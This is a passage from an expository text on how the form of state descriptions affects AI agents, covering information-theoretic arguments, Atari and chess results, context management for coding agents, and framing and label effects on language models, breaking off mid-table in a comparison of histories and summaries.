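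The strongest form of the argument for raw states is the theorem that if a description loses any information about the world state, there is at least one task in which an ideal agent does strictly worse with it than with the raw state. A designer who knows the task may be able to show that it isn't one of these, but can't do so when writing one harness for many tasks or for a task that nobody fully understands.

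Blackwell's theorem guarantees that raw records are at least as good as another description only when that description is derived from those records alone. Some pairs of descriptions can't be ranked this way. For example, if one set of labels splits health at 50 and another splits it at 33 and 66, neither set can be worked out from the other, so each is better for some tasks. A screenshot and a table of game variables can't be ranked either if each contains something the other lacks.

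The theorem also compares agents that make the best possible use of what they receive, without effort. The simple half of the proof requires that the agent can run the designer's rule itself, which a real language model may be unable to do. In the bandit experiments, for instance, GPT-4 picked the button with the highest average far less often when it had to calculate the averages from the raw list.

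### When different states look the same

Two states are aliased when they give the agent the same input. If they call for different actions, the agent has to be wrong in at least one of them, however intelligent it is.

The loss depends on how likely each state is and how much a mistake matters there. Suppose a description covers two states, and the first is the true one with probability *p*. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the losses from taking the wrong action in the first and second states. The agent does best by choosing the action with the lower expected loss, which is the smaller of *p* *c*₁ and (1 − *p*) *c*₂.

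Suppose a harness describes an aisle to a warehouse robot only as BLOCKED. In 95% of cases the obstacle is an empty box, which the robot could push aside, and in 5% it is a person. Waiting behind a box wastes one minute, and pushing a person is as bad as wasting 1,000 minutes. Always waiting wastes an average of 0.95 minutes per blocked aisle, and always pushing is as bad as wasting 50. The robot should therefore always wait, but it could avoid this delay by pushing only boxes if it knew what the obstacle was.

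This calculation assumes the robot knows what the label covers. A language model that sees only the word BLOCKED might reasonably assume it means boxes, and push. The prompt in the shooting game also left out the rules behind its labels. A harness that passed on the camera image would remove the ambiguity, at least for a model that can recognize people in images.

Raw observations can also be aliased. Mnih and colleagues point out that one Atari screen isn't enough to understand the current situation. A still image of Pong, for instance, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. They therefore gave their network the last four frames. The forgetful robot in the office building needed its history for the same reason. An agent that is given the raw state usually needs some of the past too.

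### From hand-made features to pixels

The history of game-playing programs seems to support raw input. Early neural networks for Pac-Man relied on features that people had chosen, such as the distance to the nearest ghost or pill, according to *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020). *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced Atari games as a test for learning agents and called the choice of features the most important design issue for agents that learn from reward. It tested five sets of features. The simplest recorded which of 128 colors appeared in each tile of the screen, which made 28,672 yes-or-no features. Another was designed to detect objects, and another used the console's 1,024 bits of memory instead of the screen.

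A year later, Mnih and colleagues replaced the features with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates the value of each joystick action from the pixels. They used the same network design for all seven games. The table shows average scores. Sarsa, a learning method, used the best of several sets of hand-made features, and Contingency added a learned guess about which parts of the screen the player controls.

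| Game | Sarsa | Contingency | DQN | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat both methods in every game, often by a wide margin. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, reports that a later system had succeeded at 57 Atari games by 2020.

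However, the comparison changes the learner along with its input. Sarsa and Contingency computed action values as weighted sums of their features, while DQN's deep network could build its own features. Mnih and colleagues also report a comparison that comes closer to isolating the description, and it favors the hand-made description. HyperNEAT, a method that evolves networks instead of training them, played each game in two versions. One received the locations and types of objects from a hand-made detector, and the other received a map of the screen's colors. The detector version scored higher in all seven games, for instance 3,616 against 1,332 in Beam Rider. These scores come from each version's single best episode, so they are weaker evidence than averages.

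DQN also received preprocessed frames rather than raw pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to grayscale, shrank it from 210 × 160 pixels to 110 × 84 and cropped it to a square. During training, they also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This let them use the same settings for games with very different scores, but it meant the network couldn't tell large rewards from small ones.

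A similar change took place in board games. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used hand-made features of the board along with the positions of the stones. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not use the hand-made features. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero received the board in a form based only on the rules of each game, and learned by playing against itself.

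Stockfish, then a leading chess program, by contrast described each position by features that included material, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, and scored the position as a weighted sum of them. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero also overtook the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

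This is impressive evidence that a program can do without features designed by humans, but AlphaZero also had a different search method, a deep network and 5,000 specialized processors to generate its practice games. The board is also an unusually convenient raw state because it is small and nearly everything on it can matter.

### Changing only the observations

Controlled studies better isolate the effect of observations. In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) kept the tasks and the learning algorithm fixed and changed what the agent observed, with ten training runs for each version. In three of the four tasks, simulated robots learned to hop or run. Agents given only raw sensor readings (joint angles and speeds, tilt, rotation and acceleration) learned these three tasks more slowly than agents given any other set of observations tested. Adding the robot's height and overall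 velocity helped considerably.

This supports giving an agent more information, but it doesn't favor raw sensors. A simulator can provide the robot's height and velocity directly, while a real robot usually has to estimate them from its sensors. Adding the previous observation and action also helped a little, mostly when the agent had only the raw sensors, as one would expect if different states can produce the same reading.

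When Kim and Ha added the hopping robot's distance along the track to its inputs, it learned much more slowly. An ideal agent would ignore the distance, since the right way to hop is the same everywhere. Kim and Ha suspect that such harmful inputs look useful early in training but don't matter in the long run. Adding the time, a frame counter or even random numbers made no noticeable difference.

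The robot could also come to depend on the harmful input, so a test that removes one input at a time can make a bad input look essential. Kim and Ha trained policies with dropout, which randomly blanks some of the inputs, and then replaced the position with random values. When training had blanked 10% of the inputs, randomizing the position raised the average score from 1,051 to 1,451. When training had blanked only 1%, it cut the score from 2,685 to 983, presumably because the policy had learned to use the position.

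Kim and Ha also built a search that adds groups of observations and keeps those that help. They ran it ten times on each of the three moving robots, and it selected overall velocity in 9, 10 and 7 of the runs. It selected signals that show whether a foot is touching the ground in only 0, 3 and 2 runs, although these are a standard part of robot controllers.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) ran similar experiments with a different algorithm and simulator, again with ten runs each. Removing the ground-contact signals did not change the final scores of three robots with one, two and four points of contact respectively, but it hurt a fourth robot, Ant, which has six. A designer who tested only the first three might have dropped the signals permanently.

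When a humanoid robot was given the positions of its joints, which it could have calculated from the joint angles, it learned faster but ended with the same score. An agent with enough practice could make up for a less convenient description.

Their last test of observations showed that a fitted description good enough for a skilled agent can still hold back a new learner. They trained a policy, removed its final layer, and used the output of the layer before it as the state description for new learners. These learners improved at the usual speed at first but levelled off below those that received the original state. Reda and colleagues suggest that the trained network had specialized in the states a skilled agent visits, so it gave poor descriptions of the other states, which a beginner spends much of its time exploring.

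With enough training, an agent can also perform almost equally well with different formats. *Structural Design Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested one learning system on a design task with three observation formats, training it for up to 48 hours on each. The best scores were 0.27 with a list of numbers, 0.28 with images and 0.29 with a format called TopOpt. The list of numbers was the fastest to process, but the agent took nearly 6 million episodes to reach its best score with it, compared with about 2.3 million with TopOpt.

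All these agents learned from the input they would later use. DQN trained for ten million frames on each game, and AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions in all. A frozen language model, like Gemma in the shooting game, gets no such training. These agents' success therefore shows that the raw input contained the necessary information, but it is weak evidence about whether a frozen model could use it.

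### A chess engine's output in words

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses chess to test what text leaves out. In the study, the language model Qwen3 could consult Lc0, a strong neural-network chess engine. In one version, the engine replied to each request with about 150 tokens of text listing its top moves with their probabilities and estimated values. In the other, Qwen3 also received the engine's activations, the internal numbers from which the engine computes its answer. A small added network converted the activations into 32 inputs that Qwen3 could process like words.

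S I and colleagues trained both versions in the same way, at sizes of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives scores out of 100 on three of their six tasks. The puzzle score measures how closely the model's ranking of chess puzzles matched ratings by users of the website Lichess. The move score is the percentage of positions in which the model predicted the human player's move. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the commentary.

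| Task | What the model received | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how interesting a puzzle is | Text | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| | Text and activations | 38 | 45 | 52 |
| Predicting a human's move | Text | 41 | 44 | 45 |
| | Text and activations | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| Commenting on a whole game | Text | 23 | 34 | 40 |
| | Text and activations | 52 | 66 | 75 |

The smallest model with activations beat the largest model with text alone on all three tasks. The gap was narrowest for predicting moves and widest for judging puzzles. That fits Blackwell's theorem, since a list of top moves is a reasonable description for choosing or predicting a move but contains much less information about whether people will enjoy a puzzle. Even GPT-5, a much larger model, scored only 10 on the puzzle task when given the engine's text output.

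Even so, this result doesn't show that raw states are better. Both versions could look up the board, and the position on the board determines the engine's activations, so by the data processing inequality the activations contain no information about the position that the board lacks. They added the result of the engine's analysis, in a form that the language model had learned to use.

A control experiment supports this reading. S I and colleagues filled the same 32 inputs with the output of a network that encodes the board but doesn't play chess. With this network in place of the engine, the 14B model scored 8 on puzzles, 39 on moves and 29 on commentary, no better than the text version on any of them. Scrambling the engine's activations also removed most of the benefit, so the extra inputs alone can't explain the benefit.

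The study shows that one particular text was a poor substitute for what the engine had computed. A longer text that gave a probability for every legal move might have closed some of the gap. The method also requires further training with access to the language model's weights, so a designer who uses a closed commercial model can't apply it.

### Hiding old observations or summarizing them

Programming agents accumulate raw records as they read files and run tests, and each result can add thousands of tokens to the history. In a preliminary experiment for *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that such output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. They then compared three ways to handle it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

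The first agent kept its full history. The second kept all its past reasoning and actions, but after ten turns the harness replaced each result with a short note that it had left out some lines. For the third, a language model periodically replaced 21 older turns with a summary and left the latest ten untouched. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem. "Thinking" means the model could reason at length before it acted.

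| Model | Full history | Old results hidden | Old turns summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

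In four of the five cases, the differences in solve rate could have been due to chance. Keeping everything cost about twice as much, except for Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose runs were often too short for either method to save much.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking is the exception, because it solved significantly more problems with the full history than with old results hidden or summarized. Summaries lowered its success rate by nine percentage points. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that managing the history saves money without a significant loss in performance, but their own results for this model contradict that. Over all 500 problems, the model would solve about 20 more with the full history than with old results hidden, and the runs would cost about $160 more. Many software companies would gladly pay that $8 for each extra solution.

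Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with old results hidden. With Qwen3-Coder, summaries lengthened runs by 15% compared with the full history. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, hiding old results lengthened runs instead. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary may obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. A sentence about continuing problems is a weaker signal to stop than a page of failed tests. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing how summaries report failure.

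These results favor the raw view in one respect. An agent that sees recent results word for word and loses the old ones did about as well as an agent with a written summary, or better, and the harness didn't have to select which facts to keep. It did need a suitable cutoff for old results, though. When Lindenbauer and colleagues tried the same ten-turn limit in another harness, OpenHands, performance fell sharply, then recovered when they raised the limit to 58. They think the difference arose because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, which take up much of a short window.

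A combined method hid old results first and wrote a summary only after 43 more turns had built up. On 50 problems, it cost 7% less than only hiding old results and 11% less than only writing summaries.

### The cost of reading everything

The main objection to giving an agent the raw state is that long input is hard to use. In the standard design for language models, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the input's length. Providers also charge by the token, so resending an agent's history means paying for the same old output on every turn.

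Long inputs can also reduce accuracy. Lindenbauer and colleagues report that several studies, including two from 2025, consistently find that models use their input less well as it gets longer. Models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text. In three of the five cases in the table, the cheapest method also solved slightly more problems than the full history did. These gains are consistent with the idea that extra text distracts a model, but they don't establish it because none was statistically significant.

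Blackwell's theorem doesn't account for these drawbacks because it assumes an ideal agent that reads everything perfectly and without effort. A practical compromise is to keep the raw records outside the prompt and let the agent look things up. This works well for a programming agent, which can reopen a file or rerun a test if it needs an old result. It works less well in a fast game, where the agent can't see the same moment twice and loses whatever the description left out unless the harness has stored it.

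## The case that every description is a frame

The arguments for short descriptions and for raw records are both about which facts an agent should receive. According to a third view, how the facts are presented also matters, because two descriptions can report the same facts and still lead a reader to different choices.

Every description of a world state has a slant, even one that sticks to the facts. To report a player's health, a designer has to choose between "31% health remaining" and "69% health lost". A table of raw values also has column names, units and an order that somebody picked.

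That much is hard to dispute, but a designer also needs to know how much the choice of words matters. If a different word changed one decision in ten thousand, most designers could ignore it. The view therefore depends on experiments that measure how much wording alone changes what people and models choose.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the best-known experiment. People imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programs for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths.

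| Wording | Certain program | Risky program | Share choosing the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Saves 200 people | 1/3 chance of saving 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 means 400 die. All four programs save 200 people on average. Yet most people chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths.

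Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains the reversal. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost matters less to them than the one before. As a rough illustration, suppose that gaining or losing *n* lives feels as large as √*n*. The word "saved" makes people count from 600 deaths, so saving 200 people for certain feels like a gain of √200 ≈ 14.1, and the gamble like a gain of only ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2. The word "die" makes them count from no deaths, so the certain program feels like a loss of √400 = 20, and the gamble like a smaller loss of ⅔ × √600 ≈ 16.3.

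Even this example is imperfect, because the description of the certain program says it "saves 200 people" and leaves out the other 400, while the description of the risky program covers all 600. Someone who took "200" to mean "at least 200" would have a good reason to prefer the certain program.

### Same facts or different facts

In equivalence framing, two wordings report the same facts. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) discusses a common kind in which two sentences use opposite terms to give something the same property, such as calling a glass half full or half empty. *Framing Effects and Rationality* (Sher and McKenzie) gives the example of a medical treatment that people rate more highly when they read how many patients are alive after five years than when they read how many have died.

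In emphasis framing, the wordings draw attention to different facts. "Health 31%, enemy near" and "Health 31%, health pickup near" may both be true of the same moment in a game, but the first mentions a threat and the second mentions a way to recover. Emphasis framing is therefore partly about which facts to include, which the other two views already cover. Only equivalence framing, where the wordings convey the same facts, can show that wording matters by itself.

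We can tell them apart with Larkin and Simon's test of whether each description could be constructed from the other. Reporting regret instead of payoff in the traffic game fails this test, for example, and so do several well-publicized results on language models, at least in part.

### A group choice in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a choice between options A and B, on which lives depended. Each model answered 20 times under each of two wordings, with no other instructions and no contact with other models. In outline, the wordings were:

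- Personal wording: every living human must choose A or B. If you choose A, you survive. If you choose B and less than half of people choose B, you die.
- Group wording: if more than half of people choose A, those who chose B die. If more than half choose B, everyone survives.

The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the personal wording and 68.8% with the group wording. Among replies that named an option, the figures were 4.5% and 76.5%.

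Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent and print a table of outcomes to prove it. However, their table fills in outcomes that the prompts leave out. The prompts themselves give the model this much:

| Your choice | Share of people choosing B | Your fate, personal wording | Your fate, group wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under half | Survive | Not given |
| A | Exactly half | Survive | Not given |
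| A | Over half | Survive | Survive |
| B | Under half | Die | Die |
| B | Exactly half | Not given | Not given |
| B | Over half | Not given | Survive |

The two wordings never contradict each other, and a reader can guess most of what they leave out, but the gaps line up with the models' choices. The personal wording leaves out that people who choose B survive if B wins, and models given it avoided B. The group wording leaves out that people who choose A survive if A wins, and models given it mostly avoided A. The group wording also covers what happens to everyone, while the personal wording covers only "you". This is mainly emphasis framing, and a strict test of equivalence would include all six outcomes in both wordings.

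Someone who cares only about their own survival should choose A under either wording, since nobody who chooses A dies. Someone who wants to protect others might choose B if enough people seem likely to do the same. Small changes in the wording moved most models from A to B. Among Claude models, every valid answer was A with the personal wording and B with the group wording. Mistral models went from 0% to 100% B, but DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

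The experiment used just one pair of wordings, so it can't show how large such effects usually are. Wang and Zhang suggest that isolation makes models more sensitive to framing, but they didn't test models that could communicate.

### Rewriting the scenario

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested many more choices. They collected 24,070 two-option scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal duties. Language models then rewrote the scenarios in three ways. One version emphasized a value such as safety or freedom. Another stressed the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other. The third described one option vividly, as a scene in progress.

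Hwang and colleagues counted how often each rewrite flipped a model's choice. They also counted flips after a plain paraphrase, which matters because small models often change their answer after any change in wording. The table gives both rates for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Rewrite | Llama 3.1: reframed / paraphrased | Mistral: reframed / paraphrased | Qwen2.5: reframed / paraphrased |
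|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing a value | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Short or long term | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vivid language | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Stressing a value caused 15 to 26 percentage points more flips than a paraphrase did, and changing the time frame caused 7 to 18 more. Vivid language caused no more flips than a paraphrase, so even a deliberate change of tone may have no effect beyond that of rewording. The average flip rate of 28.6% in the paper's abstract is for Llama alone, and a paraphrase would probably have caused many of those flips too.

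These rates are also likely to be higher than a designer would see from ordinary wording, because Hwang and colleagues aimed each rewrite against the option the model had originally chosen. The rewrites didn't always preserve the facts. A language model checked them and gave high average scores, but one example with a perfect score concerns the sacrifice of a child to prevent a disaster. The original says the disaster "might" end human civilization, while the rewrite calls it "certain and absolute" and makes the sacrifice the only way to prevent it. Another top-scoring rewrite changes a plan to meet a community's "immediate needs" into one to meet its "enduring needs". A model that changes its answer in such cases may be responding to new facts.

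Hwang and colleagues then looked inside the models with a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the logit lens converts the internal state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if the model had to answer at that point. Let *g* be the score of the originally chosen option minus the score of the alternative. The effect of a frame at each layer is

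Δ = *g*(framed) − *g*(original)

A negative Δ means the frame weakened the original choice. Cases where the model changed its choice looked similar to those where it didn't through most of the layers, but the two groups separated sharply in the last few. In Mistral, rewrites about time also raised the scores of tokens such as "immediate" and "instantly".

Hwang and colleagues conclude that framing acts late, close to the decision. This may be right, but flipped and unflipped cases have to differ by the last layer because they end in different answers. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, where the internal state isn't yet in a form that the output step can use.

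Changing the model's internal state gives more direct evidence. Hwang and colleagues identified the directions in which that state changed most when they rewrote the time frame or vividness, and removed those directions while the model was answering. They also added a direction linked to the model's stated values and instructed the model to rely on its core values. Together, these steps cut Llama's flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2%. Without the removal step, flips from time framing rose from 13.3% to 45.6%. The rate with no intervention was 30.2%, so the removal may partly offset an increase caused by the other two steps.

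A designer who can't access a model's internals can still reduce flips through the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task). Adding a general instruction to rely on core values cut the flip rate by 7.8 percentage points for Llama, 0.9 for Mistral and 10.3 for Qwen.

### When arithmetic settles the answer

Arithmetic problems have correct answers, so they can show whether a change in wording causes mistakes, which is harder to judge in a vote or a moral dilemma. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) used 300 such problems in *More or Less Wrong*. Each problem gives figures for two people, such as what they spent, and the model has to determine whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. The researchers added a question or remark containing "more", "less" or "equal", and tested six models in May 2025.

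They measured how often a model gave each answer among the problems it got wrong. Adding "equal" raised the share of wrong answers that were "equal" from almost none to as much as 94%. The smaller models' wrong answers often matched the added word more than 90% of the time.

The pattern was less simple for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It wrongly answered "more" 46% of the time when the prompt ended with a neutral question, 25% with a remark containing "more", and 58% with a remark containing "less". This is possibly because the paper's example remark, "Person A often spends more", is about the first person, while the answer is about the second. If the first person often spends less, the second is more likely to spend more. Sonnet may have followed the meaning of the remark while smaller models repeated its key word. Both are errors, since the figures in the problem determine the answer.

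When the models wrote out their reasoning freely, most of these error rates fell below 30%. When they had to return their reasoning and answer in a fixed data format, some calculated correctly but reported the result in the prompt's terms. For example, if the second person spent more and the prompt had stressed "less", a model might report that the first person spent less, and the researchers would record the answer as "less". For an agent, this could be as bad as a wrong calculation, because a harness that reads only a one-word answer would carry out the wrong action.

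### Labels that should make no difference

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested single labels instead of whole sentences. They told 59 versions of language models that four labels were arbitrary and meaningless, then asked them to pick one. Each test had 50 requests, with the labels in varying orders. Choices were significantly uneven in 743 of the 1,053 tests with enough usable answers. This included 55% of the tests with codes such as ZK and RV, 79% of those with labels that suggest an order, such as A1, and 78% of those with familiar words.

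In one test, Command R Plus picked "risky" in 47 of 49 usable answers. In another, GPT-5.5 picked "stable" in 44 of 50. So a designer can't assume that every model will avoid an alarming word.

The order of the options also affected what models chose. Grok 3 picked whichever option came first in all 50 trials of one test, but a Cohere model given the same codes picked RV in 47 of 48 trials, wherever it appeared. Across 711 tests of position, models favored the first option in 266 and avoided it in 211.

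None of these choices was wrong, because any label was acceptable. Satla and Nagaraj had also requested a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, so some repetition was to be expected. To see whether labels affect answers that can be wrong, they gave each of 41 versions 60 multiple-choice reasoning questions. For each question, the version answered the original, a copy with the letters moved to different options, a copy with the options reordered, and an exact repeat.

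The exact repeat shows how often a model changes its answer even when the presentation stays the same. In a group of 18 versions, changing the letters altered 6.7 more answers per 100 than repetition did, and changing the order altered 8.2 more. In a second group of ten versions, the figures were 11.8 and 16.6. In a third group of 13, both were below 1. The groups differed in both models and settings, so these figures can't show why the third group was steadier.

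Accuracy alone can hide such changes. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly with both the original letters and the new ones, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, which left accuracy the same, and one went from one wrong answer to another. Only four answers changed when the questions were repeated exactly. GPT-4o was right in all three presentations (original, relabeled and reordered) on just 31 questions. Satla and Nagaraj picked this example after seeing the data, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

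Similarly, a game-playing agent might win 46% of its matches with each of two sets of health labels, but retreat in different situations and win different matches. A designer who compared only the win rates would conclude that the labels made no difference.

### From "31%" to "LOW"

No published study appears to have tested whether an agent acts more cautiously when its condition is described as "LOW" rather than "31%". In the closest experiments, researchers labeled options or places instead of an agent's condition.

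In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), models chose between options that each had a label and a written definition. In one set of tests, misleading labels reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to chance when the researchers took its choice from the scores it gave each option. Its accuracy was 85% when it wrote out an answer. This suggests that a label can outweigh an explicit definition, but the effect depends on how the harness extracts the model's choice.

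Satla and Nagaraj also had models search a 25-cell grid for the highest reward. In one version, the best cell was named "danger" and a less valuable cell was named "reward". Models reached the best cell 36% of the time, compared with 46% when the cells had place names or random symbols. The words may not explain this gap, because models did almost as badly with plain coordinates (37%). Each set of names also had only one arrangement on each grid, so the effect of a word can't be separated from the effect of its location.

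The word "LOW" plausibly invites caution in a way that "31%" may not. But a model that sees only "LOW" might instead retreat because the exact figure is missing and the player could have just 5% health left.

A cleaner test would use the boundary between two labels. A researcher could take otherwise identical moments from the shooting game and compare "MEDIUM (34%)" with "LOW (33%)", then "34%" with "33%". One point of health should rarely change the best action, so if the model retreats much more often at 33% only when the labels are present, the labels must be the cause. The researcher would also need to repeat identical prompts to measure how much the model's choices vary when nothing changes.

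### What a choice of words tells the reader

The main reply to the framing view is that a jump in retreats at the boundary, if it occurred, could be reasonable rather than an error. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings can carry information. For instance, someone who has watched a full glass drain to the middle is more likely to call it half empty than half full. A listener who hears "half empty" therefore has some evidence that the glass was full before.

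Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to their decision from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are information equivalent, not just logically equivalent.

A calculation shows how the argument applies to a health label. Suppose that 31% health is dangerous in half of all games. Designers use "LOW" for it in 80% of the games where it is dangerous and in 20% of the others. The probability that 31% is dangerous, given that the designer called it "LOW", is

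(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A reader who sees "LOW (31%)" in an unfamiliar game should worry more than one who sees only "31%", because people usually have a reason to call something low. A language model could reasonably make the same inference.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, found evidence that people draw inferences from wording. They gave 597 people a report that boys and girls did equally well at math. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which implies that boys set the standard, and half read that boys do as well as girls. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally better. Most named the sentence about equal performance as an influence on their judgment. Among those who didn't name it, 77% chose boys after reading the first version and 35% after the second, compared with 51% and 29% among those who did.

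Holmes and colleagues separately tested how well people could infer a speaker's beliefs from this kind of sentence. Participants whose choice matched what the wording implied averaged 80%, and the others averaged 70%. The correlation is modest, but if framing effects came from careless reading, one would expect the opposite.

The study also shows a limit of the reply. The report gave no evidence that either group was naturally better, so people who drew that conclusion were inferring what the writer might believe, and the writer could be wrong. The labels in the shooting game carry the same risk. They divide the health bar into equal thirds, which suggests that the designers wanted a simple rule and had not worked out when a player should run. If so, "LOW" is weak evidence of danger, and a model that treats it as an expert's warning will be misled.

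The information leakage reply works best when a speaker might have chosen the wording for a reason. In the vote that Wang and Zhang described, the phrase "everyone will survive" could suggest that the person asking cares about the whole group, so a model might reasonably give more weight to others. But the reply doesn't excuse mistakes about a date or a sum, because the correct date is the same whether it appears under A or B, and a remark about someone's usual spending doesn't change the sum.

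Designers can decide whether a model's inference from a health label is justified, because they set the threshold for the label. If they set "LOW" at the level where retreating becomes worthwhile, a model is right to become more cautious when it sees the word.

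## Whether agents gain from less information or from better organised information

When a harness replaces a long record with a short one, the short one is worded differently, takes up less of the prompt, leaves out some facts and arranges the rest differently. Any of these changes could explain why agents often do better with short descriptions.

In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), the language model Sonnet 5.0 directed a team of robots on rescue missions. Its success rate was 83.1% with the full history in the prompt and 98.1% with a summary instead. The summary also cut token use by about two thirds. The paper suggests that the longer prompt confused the model. That may be right, but the summary might also have helped by putting the facts in a more usable form.

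A summary usually contains less information than the record it was made from, so comparing how agents perform with each doesn't show whether they gain from less information or from better organisation. *AndroTMem* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps on a screen, compares a raw record of past steps with a summary and a set of structured notes. It argues that only the structure differs, since all three come from the same record, but the amount of information probably differs too. The traffic experiment had a similar flaw, so separating the two explanations requires experiments that change either the amount of information or its organisation while holding the other fixed.

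### What extra length costs

The simplest explanation is that long prompts are harder to use, whatever they contain. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on math, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could find every relevant fact. It also fell when the extra text was blank space, and when the researchers masked it so that the models couldn't attend to it.

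*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that masking is a misleading test. Masked tokens keep their places in the sequence, which leaves long gaps that do not occur in training. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 99% when neutral filler was visible and 48% to 54% when the same filler was masked.

Blank space is also a poor test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

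In these tests, the kind of extra text mattered more than the amount. An agent's old observations are probably a harmful kind, because they resemble current ones. For example, "the key is on the table" may have been true only ten steps ago, but it looks the same as a current observation.

Removing old text can also change how long an agent keeps working. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let search agents see only their five most recent results. The agent that gained most improved by 11.7 percentage points, but it also made 53.5 more tool calls per question, so some of the gain may have come from extra searching. The agent that scored highest with all results visible lost 1.1 points when old results were hidden.

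### Full histories and 25-token summaries

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, ran the broadest comparison of state descriptions for frozen language models. They used eight open-weight models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters, and three environments:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves three disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
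- Messenger, in which the agent picks up a message on a grid and carries it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The game uses varying synonyms for the three, so the agent has to work out which is which.
- BabyAI, with five tasks that range from walking to an object to putting one object next to another.

Each prompt contained a manual, the current observation, the available actions and an account of the past. In the first experiment, Wong and colleagues varied only the account of the past. It was either the full history or a summary that the same model rewrote after every step, with instructions to use at most 25 tokens.

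The table shows average scores, where 1 means the agent completed the task. Most entries come from ten runs. An asterisk marks a difference that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Model | Hanoi, history | Hanoi, summary | Messenger, history | Messenger, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.14* |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.08 | 0.39* | 0.11 | 0.05 |
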